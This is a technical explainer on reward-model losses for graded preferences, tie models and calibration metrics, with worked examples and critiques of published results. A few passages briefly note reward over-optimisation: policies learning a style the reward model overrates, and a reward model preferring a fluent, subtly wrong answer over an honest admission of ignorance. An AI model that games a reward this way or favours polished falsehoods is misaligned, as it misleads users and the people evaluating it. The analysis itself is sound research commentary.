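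Suppose annotators grade their preferences as 1 ("slightly better"), 2 ("better") or 3 ("much better"). Let $m$ be the grade, and let $d$ be the score of the response the annotator preferred minus the score of the other. The table gives five losses for a single label and each loss's best-fitting gap when 70 percent of annotators prefer response A and 30 percent prefer B. Under "equal grades", everyone gives a grade of 1. Under "strong minority", B's supporters give a grade of 3.

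| Method | Loss for one label | Equal grades | Strong minority | Meaning of the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.85 | 0.85 | Log-odds of the vote share |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ | 1.43 | 1.31 | A blend of vote share and margins |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.85 | −0.25 | Log-odds of the weighted vote share |
| Soft target | $-\sigma(m)\log\sigma(d)-\sigma(-m)\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.37 | 0.10 | Log-odds of the average target |
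| Regression | $(d-m)^2$ | 0.40 | −0.20 | Average grade, counting B's as negative |

A margin of 1, whichever response wins, widens the gap from 0.85 to 1.43. At a gap of 0.85, the margin raises the upward pull of each vote for A from 0.30 to 0.54 and the downward pull of each vote for B from 0.70 to 0.86. The total upward and downward pulls balance at a gap of 1.43. A developer who put this gap into the logistic function would forecast that 81 percent of people prefer A. With a margin of 3 on every vote, the gap would be 3.29 and the forecast 96 percent.

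The strong minority resembles the students who needed the grants in the college admissions example. Scaling counts each of B's votes three times, turning 70 against 30 into 70 against 90, so B gets the higher score. That is the right order if the aim is to maximise average benefit, but it depends on the weight being 3; with a weight of 2, A would still lead by 0.15. The margin loss keeps A well ahead because the gradient from one vote on the score difference can never exceed 1 in size, however large the vote's margin.

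Scaling doesn't make the gap a measure of strength either. When everyone prefers A, the best-fitting gap is infinite whether they all say "slightly better" or "much better". The soft target and regression instead give a unanimous pair a gap equal to its grade. That gap measures strength if the grades are evenly spaced, so that "much better" is worth exactly three times "slightly better". Whitfill and Slocum's regression on stated amounts of money avoids this assumption by letting labellers choose the numbers.

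### Margins and soft targets in practice

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, introduced the margin loss for reward models. Annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and one version of the loss gave these grades margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The margin improved accuracy on pairs whose responses clearly differed, and a larger margin improved it further. The margin also shifted the distribution of scores. This shift is expected because, for a unanimous pair, the loss with a margin of 3 has the same slope as the plain loss at a score gap 3 points smaller. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

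Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the margin to DPO, where the gap is between implicit rewards. A response's implicit reward is a constant times the log of its probability under the trained policy relative to the reference policy. They justify the loss by adding Gumbel noise to both implicit rewards. If $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the noisy rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, and $\Delta$ is the offset, then

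$$P(R_w - R_l > \Delta) = \sigma(d - \Delta).$$

The formula $\sigma(d-\Delta)$ correctly gives the probability that A beats B by more than $\Delta$, but this differs from the probability that an annotator who has to pick a winner picks A. With a gap $d$ of 0.85 and an offset $\Delta$ of 1, A beats B by more than the offset in 46 percent of cases, B beats A by more than the offset in 14 percent, and neither does in the other 40 percent. The annotator still picks a winner in that 40 percent.

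Amini and colleagues usually set the offset to the logarithm of the difference between two quality scores, which makes it negative when the scores differ by less than 1. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to score them. Reviews classified as negative score from 0 to 0.5, and those classified as positive score from 1.5 to 2. Two positive reviews with scores of 1.9 and 1.8 get an offset of −2.3. At equal implicit rewards, the slope of the loss for this pair is 0.09 instead of the usual 0.5, so the pair has little effect on training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving near-ties less weight.

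Offsets without the logarithm, which are always positive, also did better than plain DPO, but the policy then had to move about two and a half times as far from the reference policy in KL divergence to reach the same sentiment score. In a test on summaries with human quality ratings, GPT-4 preferred the offset method's summaries to plain DPO's 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 percent of the time at five levels of sampling randomness. With 100 posts per level, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 is more than two standard errors above 50.

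*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the offset method and SimPO, another variant of DPO, as a single loss with a target margin. "Target" is slightly misleading, because for a unanimous pair the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past the margin. SimPO gives every pair the same margin, so its margin contains no information about strength.

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) turn the difference $m$ between two quality ratings into a soft target, a preference probability of $\sigma(\gamma m)$, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\gamma m$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, a difference of three points gives a target of 0.82 and a gap of 1.5. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles every gap, even though the ratings stay the same. Kim and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by accuracy on validation data, which depends only on the order of the responses,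 so there is no reason to expect 82 percent of people to prefer the higher-rated response in this example.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 7.53 after training on GPT-4's ratings, compared with 7.40 for plain DPO. The advantage was larger after training on SHP, a dataset that scores Reddit replies by upvotes minus downvotes, with 7.23 against 6.49. Upvotes are an odd measure of preference strength, since the difference between two replies' scores also depends on how many people read the thread.

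### The matched comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared plain, margin and scaled Bradley–Terry losses with regression on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response separately on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then graded their preference between the two responses from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

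The grades run from −3 to 3 and leave out zero. For each pair, the team took the three most similar grades and discarded the pair if those grades spanned more than two points, which removed 10 percent of pairs. It then averaged the three grades and discarded the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

These filters removed every split vote among the grades that the team kept. Opposing grades of −1 and 1 are exactly two points apart, but three such grades average at most a third of a point from zero, which rounds to zero. Any other opposing grades are too far apart. In each remaining pair, all the grades behind the label therefore favour the same response, so the best-fitting gap for each pair on its own is infinite under all three Bradley–Terry losses. The strength labels can only affect how strongly training widens each pair's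 gap and which pairs the model fits poorly when it can't fit them all.

All models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table lists their RewardBench scores. Its second column is for Bradley–Terry models that were initialized from the trained helpfulness regression model.

| Loss | From the language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
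| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling had the highest score of the three Bradley–Terry losses in both columns. The margin made no difference to the overall score from the first starting point, but it raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8. Regression did about as well as scaling, so separate ratings and direct comparisons seem to be about equally useful if the loss uses the grades. The team extrapolated the weights from the regression model through the scaled model and reached 94.1, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time.

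Margins probably do worse than scaling because scaling concentrates training much more on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, and correcting those errors raises accuracy. For a pair with a grade of 3, if the preferred response trails by 3, the scaled loss has a slope of 2.86 and the margin loss 1.00. If it already leads by 3, the slopes are 0.14 and 0.50. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that margins do worse because they penalise correct predictions. If the preferred response in the same pair leads by only 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. They say this could drive the model away from predictions that were already right, but minimising the margin loss always widens the gap in the correct direction.

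The comparison doesn't show whether the grades helped as measures of strength or of reliability. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so scaling gives less weight to the labels most likely to be wrong. Randomly shuffling the weights would at least have shown whether the grades mattered. The differences are also small, and for each model the team reported the best RewardBench score among four saved versions.

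The annotation guidelines make it implausible to read the labels as strict measures of strength. Annotators are told to use "much better" only for large differences, but these include both a correct answer against an incorrect one and a major difference in formatting. Correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting an unreadable layout would both get a grade of 3.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena-Hard, the policies scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin loss and 52.9 with the scaled loss. The original Llama model scored 55.7. The researchers take the results as support for scaling, but the scores for the three losses differ by much less than the margin of error, which is nearly 3 points.

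*Beyond Binary Preferences* later trained reward models from three smaller language models on two datasets. Among the older methods, scaling had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six settings, soft labels in two and margins in one. The advantage of scaling in HelpSteer2-Preference therefore doesn't carry over reliably to other models.

### Adjusting margins for noisy prompts

A fixed margin ignores the possibility that judgments are noisier on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale $q$ for each prompt. If $g$ is the implicit reward gap and $m$ the margin, there are two places to put the scale inside the logistic function:

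$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{q} - m\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma\!\left(\frac{g-m}{q}\right).$$

With $m = 1$ and $q = 2$, the first version gives a probability of one half at a gap of 2, because the margin is in units of noise. The second still gives one half at a gap of 1, because the margin is in units of reward, but its loss is less sensitive to deviations from that point. When $q = 1$, both are the same as an ordinary margin.

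As with any noise spread, votes alone can't separate the scale from the reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues prove when known margins resolve this in the second version. Suppose an analyst knows the value of $(g-m)/q$ for three comparisons on one prompt: A over B, B over C and A over C. Adding the first two values and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves

$$-\frac{m_{AB}+m_{BC}-m_{AC}}{q}.$$

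If all three margins are 1, this equals $-1/q$, so we can calculate the scale from it. If they are 1, 1 and 2, it equals zero and we can't. In general, the margins determine the scale unless we can assign each response a number so that every margin is the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. The strength reading requires perfectly additive strength labels, which therefore never determine the scale.

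The result is of little use for current datasets. The condition holds for no prompt in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of 22,756 prompts in its successor, HelpSteer3, if we exclude one accidental comparison of a response with itself in each dataset. Even for those 12, the labels don't provide the values of $(g-m)/q$ that the proof assumes are known.

Khorasani and colleagues instead predict the scale from features of the prompt. They train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each policy to calculate implicit reward gaps on the prompts it wasn't trained on. A small network then learns a scale between 0.5 and 2. The scale tends to be larger where the gap falls short of its margin and smaller where the gap exceeds it. A large scale may mean that annotators were unsure, but it may also mean that the task was hard or the auxiliary policy was poor.

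They also divide the log probability ratio behind each implicit reward by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, so that length alone can't produce a large gap. The table gives win rates against plain DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, for policies with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|
| Margin matching | 45.8% |
| DPO with an offset | 52.8% |
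| Learned scale, margin in units of noise | 53.3% |
| Margin without a learned scale | 54.8% |
| Learned scale, margin in units of reward | 55.8% |
| Length-normalised margin without a learned scale | 56.6% |
| SimPO | 58.9% |
| Length-normalised margin with a learned scale | 65.3% |

Each figure has a confidence interval of about ±3.4 points. The learned scale added one point without length normalisation and nearly nine points with it, so the benefit comes mainly from the combination. The full method requires training the five auxiliary policies. The team also didn't retune all the competing methods.

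Skywork's reward model judged the answers in this experiment, so the results show which policy's answers that model scores higher. People might judge differently, particularly if the policies have learned a style that the reward model overrates. A second test used GPT-4.1 as the judge on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a policy's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for length, the full method won 21.6 percent of comparisons, the version without a learned scale 17.8 percent and plain DPO 16.4 percent. This ranking matches the first experiment's, but neither test used human judges.

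Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strength labels in HelpSteer3 predict agreement. They set aside one annotator's vote and looked at pairs where the others agreed on the winner. When the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, the held-out vote matched theirs 96.4 percent of the time. When it was higher, all of the nearly 4,000 held-out votes matched. A filter like the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would produce this pattern automatically, because if two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one gave a grade of 2 or more, and an opposing vote would be at least three points away. The result may therefore not show that grades track reliability.

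### Two kinds of tie

The losses so far have no place for an annotator who finds two responses equally good. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added one to the Bradley–Terry model. In their version, an annotator declares a winner only if its noisy lead exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B\text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

where $d$ is A's score minus B's, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The formula for a win is the same as in the margin loss, and the tie accounts for the 40 percent of cases that the offset derivation left out.

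Including the ties changes the fitted gap considerably. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer A, 17 prefer B and 43 call it a tie, so that A gets 70 percent of the decisive votes. The Rao–Kupper model fits these numbers exactly with a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.59. Discarding the ties and using the plain loss gives a gap of 0.86, and adding a margin of 1 to that loss raises the gap to 1.44. Using a margin without ties therefore increases the gap, while the Rao–Kupper model, which would justify the margin's formula, reduces it.

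In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) use the Rao–Kupper model in DPO with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Training on a tie moves the implicit reward gap towards zero, whereas plain DPO has to treat one of the tied responses as the winner. They built training sets from UltraFeedback and counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. When a fifth of the training pairs were ties, their method was 76.4 percent accurate on decisive test pairs, and plain DPO was 75.0 percent accurate. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, their method scored 78.5 percent and plain DPO 76.3 percent with ties, but without ties their method scored 76.8 percent and plain DPO 77.5 percent. The method seems to help mainly when the training data include ties.

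A tied score can also hide disagreement. The gap is zero if 100 annotators all call two responses equal, and also if 50 strongly prefer A and 50 strongly prefer B. The Rao–Kupper model would need a very large threshold to fit the first case and a threshold of zero to fit the second, but it normally has a single threshold for the whole dataset. A developer has to look at the individual votes to learn whether users would accept either response or half of them would object.

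HelpSteer2's annotators couldn't declare a tie, so the zeros in its data come from averaging slight preferences in opposite directions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trains on this dataset with a model that extends the Rao–Kupper idea to several grades. The model learns a series of thresholds that divide the noisy reward difference into intervals, one for each grade. The middle interval is meant for responses that are "approximately equal" or too close to call, but for HelpSteer2 it represents mild disagreement between annotators.

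Learning the thresholds means that no one has to decide in advance how far apart the grades are. On 448 held-out pairs, this model predicted the exact grade 29.7 percent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. The best results for the older losses, with thresholds fitted after training, were 16.1 and 48.7 percent. This is good evidence that the size of a reward gap can contain information about grades if training uses the grades in this way.

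Two other results in the paper are weaker than they look. When the ordinal model ranked a RewardBench pair incorrectly, it scored the wrong response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. But the ordinal model's training penalizes large thresholds, which also restrains the scale of the scores, and dividing all of the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its errors just as much. The ordinal model's RewardBench average was 84.3 percent with the original training grades and stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 percent when the team shifted those grades by one level. This may show robustness, but it also suggests that RewardBench is a poor test of whether strength labels are accurate.

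### Predicting a whole distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probabilities come from the language model's own predictions for the next token, restricted to the nine digits. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are independent ratings drawn from the distributions for two responses, the model's preference probability is

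$$P(A \succ B) = P(S_A > S_B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(S_A=i)\,P(S_B<i).$$

The method uses the distribution's average rating as the single reward. The distribution can also distinguish the two kinds of tie, which one score can't. Suppose response A is certain to be rated 5, and response B is equally likely to be rated 1 or 9. Both average 5, so the reward gap is zero, but B's distribution indicates that people may be sharply divided about it.

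Training on winners doesn't guarantee that this interpretation is correct. The formula counts equal ratings as a win for neither response. If two responses are equally good and annotators guess between them, a model that rates both 5 with certainty would therefore give every observed choice a probability of zero. The distributions in the example would give each response a one-half probability of winning, which fits the guesses as well as any distributions could. A distribution with two peaks may therefore reflect guessing instead of real disagreement.

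Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of the ratings. To help fix this level, the paper adds a label to each response: "bad" for ratings of 1 to 3, "normal" for 4 to 6 and "good" for 7 to 9. These labels serve a similar purpose to Fang and colleagues' anchors. To test the trained model, the paper used 100 responses that experts had chosen as good and 100 that they had chosen as bad. The model rated most of the good responses in the top range and most of the bad ones in the bottom range.

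The paper compares the method with Bradley–Terry models on role-play conversations. With additional general training data, the overall score was 66.3 for the plain loss, 67.9 with a margin, 68.1 for the rating distribution and 70.2 for the rating distribution with quality labels. Predicting a distribution was barely better than adding a margin, and most of the further gain came from the quality labels, which rate each response on its own.

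## Checking which reading a trained reward model supports

Only a test on new judgments can show what a reward model's gaps mean, even if the model was trained on vote shares or strength labels. Pair accuracy tests the rank-only reading. Testing the probability reading requires comparing the gaps with repeated votes, and testing the strength reading requires comparing them with separate evidence of how much better one response is.

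### Three tests on five pairs

Suppose 100 people vote on each of five pairs, and another group states what the better response is worth. A reward model produces the gaps in the third column.

| First and second response | Votes for the first | Reward gap | Predicted probability | Prediction after halving the gap | Stated worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and misspelt text | 98% | 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 0.2 |
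| Accurate and dangerous medical advice | 98% | 7 | 99.9% | 97.1% | 100 |
| Complete and incomplete recipe | 89% | 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10 |
| Short and long summary | 80% | 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 5 |
| Formal and casual email | 40% | 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 5 |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. It is 80 percent here, because the model gets only the email pair wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this kind of accuracy the primary metric for reward models in RLHF, and extends it to prompts with several rejected responses, where the preferred response must score higher than all of them. Random guessing then scores 25 percent on a test with four responses per prompt, such as RewardBench 2. Disagreement between people also limits accuracy when the test labels are individual votes. A model that always picked the majority's choice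 would match 85 percent of the votes in the table, and this model matches 81 percent.

For the probability reading, a developer can sort pairs into bins by predicted probability and list the average prediction in each bin beside the observed vote share. This is a reliability table. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses it into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{vote share}_m - \text{average prediction}_m\,\big|,$$

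where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. With bins ten percentage points wide, the ECE in the example is 0.11.

*RewardUQ* (2026) computes the ECE with every pair in both orders. Otherwise, a dataset that always lists the winner first would show a vote share of 100 percent in every bin. But even a useless model can have a low ECE. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that a model that always predicts the dataset's average has an ECE of zero. With both orders included, that average is one half, so a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly calibrated by this measure.

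The Brier score and the log loss catch this failure. The Brier score is the average of $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if a vote goes to the first response and 0 otherwise. The log loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on held-out votes. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The model with equal scores everywhere gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, while the model in the table gets 0.132 and 0.44. If the true vote share is $p$, the expected Brier score for a pair is

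$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from disagreement among voters, and no model can remove it. In the example it averages 0.107, which is most of the model's Brier score.

For the strength reading, *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation (PDC). If $u$ is the true value of a response and $r$ is its reward score, then for randomly drawn responses $X$ and $X'$

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\ |r(X)-r(X')|\big).$$

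The absolute values discard the sign of each difference, so the measure ignores ordering errors. A reward model that reversed the sign of every true score would have a pair accuracy of zero and a PDC of 1. The paper defines PDC this way to measure distance separately from accuracy, so a developer has to report both.

The PDC of the five pairs, with stated worth as the true difference, is 0.44, but it falls to −0.52 without the medical pair. A few very valuable improvements can therefore decide the result, and a developer should check how much it changes when they are left out. The correlation can also be high when every gap is off by the same amount. If three improvements on different prompts are worth 1, 2 and 4 and have gaps of 6, 7 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though each gap is 5 too large. Two improvements worth 1 each then have a combined gap of 12, while one improvement worth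 2 has a gap of 7. The strength reading therefore also requires the line through the points to pass through zero.

Real datasets don't contain true values, so outside simulations the PDC needs a substitute for them, such as the amounts of money in CardinalPrefs. In *ResponseRank*'s simulations, plain Bradley–Terry models consistently had a PDC above zero, even where the simulated annotators made no errors and the labels recorded only order. The paper attributes this partly to the smoothness of neural networks, which tend to give similar items similar scores. This somewhat supports the view that ordinary reward models learn something about strength. But the paper's models trained on shuffled response times also had a PDC above zero, so a positive value is easy to reach.

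### Fitting a temperature

All five predictions in the table are too high. The usual repair is to divide every gap by a temperature $T$ and choose the $T$ that minimises the log loss on a separate set of votes:

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{T}\right).$$

For the five pairs, the best temperature is 2.0, which gives the predictions in the fifth column. The ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.06, the Brier score from 0.132 to 0.118 and the log loss from 0.44 to 0.37. (A real test would use different pairs for fitting and for measuring.)

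Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of a gap, so accuracy stays at 80 percent and the model still picks the wrong email. The PDC stays at 0.44 because a correlation doesn't depend on units. The spelling correction still has a larger gap than the medical one (4 against 3.5), although it is worth 1/500 as much. Good calibration after fitting a temperature is therefore no evidence for the strength reading. One temperature also can't correct errors that differ from pair to pair. The prediction is now 7 points too low for the summaries and 22 points too high for the emails.

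*WildReward* (2026) fits an offset as well as a scale, so the probability that the first response wins is $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$. It fits both on half of the pairs in a part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, and reports an ECE of 2.76 percent on the other half. This is a good result for the reward model with the fitted correction, but it doesn't show that the raw gaps were calibrated. The offset is also hard to justify for preferences. If $b = 0.2$ and two responses have equal scores, each has a 55 percent chance of winning when listed first, so the two probabilities add up to 110 percent instead of 100.

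### What one vote per pair can check

Most test sets record a single vote for each pair. Suppose a reward model predicts 70 percent for the first response in each of 1,000 pairs, and the first response wins 700 of the votes. The model is calibrated on average. But these votes could come from people who split 70 to 30 on every pair, or from people who all agree on every pair, preferring the first response in 700 and the second in 300.

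We can't distinguish these cases from single votes. The ECE is about zero and the Brier score is about 0.21 in both. The 0.21 comes entirely from disagreement between voters in the first population, while in the second it is all error that a better model could avoid.

A second vote on each pair separates them. Two randomly chosen people would disagree on 42 percent of the pairs in the first population and on none in the second. The two votes also give an estimate of the model's error on individual pairs. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent votes on the same pair, the average of

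$$(y_1-q)(y_2-q)$$

is $(p-q)^2$, the squared distance between the prediction and the true vote share. It comes out at zero for the first population and 0.21 for the second. Two votes say little about any one pair, but over a thousand pairs they show whether the model knows which ones people dispute. As Zhang and colleagues found on MultiPref, small gaps may fail to pick out the pairs that divide people.

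### Measured calibration errors

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) includes an early calibration plot for chatbot preferences. The plot groups held-out pairs by the size of the reward gap and compares the accuracy in each group with the logistic curve. Models trained and tested on helpfulness data alone followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their reward gaps implied.

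The researchers took this as a reason to trust the scores as a reward, within the range they had tested. They treated reward gaps, win rates and Elo differences as interchangeable, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The plots are good evidence that the probability reading can hold on average for familiar data. But the researchers had discarded every comparison in which the annotator chose the weakest available preference, so the closest comparisons were missing. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80 percent of the data, so the plots may mostly reflect the preferences of a small group.

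Calibration was also worse on unfamiliar text. On a separate set of comparisons, some written by the researchers, the model was confidently wrong three times. Each time it scored a polished but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with subtle errors higher than "I don't know the answer". Bai and colleagues also found significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher.

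Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) later measured such errors in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained reward models on a mixture of preference datasets covering chat, summaries and answers to questions. Mixing the data typically made calibration worse than training on each dataset separately, even when accuracy did not fall. They then reweighted the datasets at each training step to limit the influence of each one's peculiarities. For their reward model with seven billion parameters, this halved the ECE on helpfulness and harmlessness data from 0.028 to 0.014, while accuracy stayed at about 72 percent. The reweighted model also produced smaller reward differences. Two models can therefore rank pairs equally well but predict noticeably different probabilities, though both errors here are small.

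Some low calibration errors come from tests that don't measure how people's votes divide. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench of 26.7 percent for an untrained baseline, 10.6 percent for its rating-distribution model and 5.2 percent for the version with quality labels. GPT-4o and human checkers had verified one correct label for each item, so the probabilities describe the chance of being right, not how people divide. Accuracy also rose from 69.6 to 81.0 and then 90.9 percent, which could explain much of the improvement. If a model always reported 95 percent confidence, the same rise in accuracy would reduce its ECE from about 25 to about 4 percent without any improvement in how it estimates uncertainty.

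In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models' scores predicted which of four responses was correct. They used the models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that use the Bradley–Terry loss. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small error can make a whole answer wrong.

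The formula in their appendix computes the probability of a response by dividing its raw score by the sum of all four scores. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so the result is arbitrary too. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives the first response 40 percent. Adding 10 to every score gives it 27 percent, although no preference has changed. The usual formula exponentiates the scores first and gives 48 percent in both cases. If the team ran the calculation as printed, the reported errors don't measure calibration in the Bradley–Terry sense.

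Thies and colleagues' theoretical results don't depend on this formula. They prove that correct probabilities for every pair don't guarantee correct probabilities for whole rankings. Suppose all six orders of responses A, B and C are equally common, but a model assigns a probability of one third to each of ABC and CBA and one twelfth to each of the other four. The model correctly predicts an even split for every pair, but it gives B a 17 percent chance of coming first instead of 33 percent. A developer who wants to know how likely a response is to be the best of several therefore has to test that directly.

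### Judges that state a probability

A developer can also train a language model to state the probability directly, instead of converting a gap into a probability. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging with Confidence* with judges, which are language models that compare two responses. Such a judge doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula because it never assigns separate scores.

In one version, the judge learned by reinforcement learning from a single vote on each of 50,000 prompts. It output a probability $q$ that the second response wins and received a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, which is 1 minus the Brier score for that vote. If 70 percent of voters prefer the second response, the average reward is 0.79 for a forecast of 70 percent, 0.70 for 100 percent, and 0.75 for 50 percent. The average reward is highest when the forecast matches the vote share, even though the judge never sees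 that share. In another version, the judge learned to copy vote shares from 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, so both methods used 50,000 votes.

Li and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash play randomly chosen personas and vote in place of people. The test set contained 1,000 prompts with ten of these votes each. The table gives the results for judges built on Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google. The last column is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the vote share.

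| Judge | Agreement with majority | ECE | Squared error per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from its output probabilities | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.116 |
| The same with a fitted temperature | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Trained on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Trained with the log score | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.093 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.076 |

The temperature cut the ECE by about a third and could not change agreement. It also gave a lower ECE than training with the Brier score did. But the Brier-trained judge's predictions were closer to the vote shares of individual pairs and matched the majority's choice more often, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the wrong judge. With a second base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the Brier-trained judge was better on all three measures.

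These results are good evidence that a model can learn about divided opinion from many single votes, at least when the voters are simulated. They don't show that the model's probabilities match human disagreement, since personas played by one model may differ in narrower or stranger ways than people do. On the PandaLM dataset, the trained Gemma judge's choices matched those of human annotators 73.2 percent of the time, more often than GPT-4's did, but this comparison didn't test its probabilities.

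### Two other meanings of "calibrated"

Some papers use "calibrated" in a sense unrelated to vote shares. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the calibrated reward of a response as the chance that it scores higher than a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. A response that beats 90 of 100 such samples gets 0.9, even if it leads each of them by only 0.01, a gap for which a Bradley–Terry model would predict nearly even votes.

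The transformation keeps the order of responses to a prompt and discards the size of the gaps, so it fits the rank-only reading. It also puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1. Balashankar and colleagues use the result as a reward in training. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 then counts the same on the spelling prompt as on the medical prompt, even though the two improvements may not be equally valuable.

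Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use "calibrated" for agreement with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They found that reward models overrate some chatbots relative to their standing with human voters, particularly chatbots that had themselves undergone preference training. Their remedy is to add one offset $\Delta$ to the scores of all the overrated chatbot's responses. If $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$ are the scores of the overrated chatbot and a reference chatbot on prompt $i$, they choose $\Delta$ so that

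$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R\big)$$

comes as close as possible to the win rate implied by the two chatbots' Elo ratings. They then record which response wins on each prompt after the adjustment and train the reward model further on these winners.

Unlike a temperature, the offset can change which response wins, but it corrects only an average. Suppose a chatbot is 100 Elo points behind the reference, so it should win 36 percent of the time. The reward model overrates it, giving it a lead of 1.39 on every prompt, or an 80 percent chance of winning. An offset of −1.96 corrects the predicted win rate to 36 percent, but it also makes the chatbot lose on every prompt, so the new training data contains no wins for it. Real gaps vary between prompts, so the effect is milder in practice, but recording only the winners still doesn't preserve the win rate.

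Zhu, Tan and colleagues applied the method to five reward models with 20,000 prompts. Skywork, which overrated the chosen chatbot most, improved from 69.9 to 71.5 percent on RM-Bench, and from 68.7 to 73.9 percent on the benchmark's chat questions. Further training without the offset changed almost nothing, so the offset probably caused the gain. The reward model with the smallest initial bias got slightly worse. The method appears useful for removing a known bias, but much less useful as general training.

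### Predicting how well a policy will turn out

Developers mostly care about these measures because training a policy is expensive and a good test could save them from using a bad reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures predict the result of that training. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one copy per reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response was paired with a lower-ranked one as the preferred response. They then trained a copy on these pairs with DPO. People on Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models without knowing which was which.

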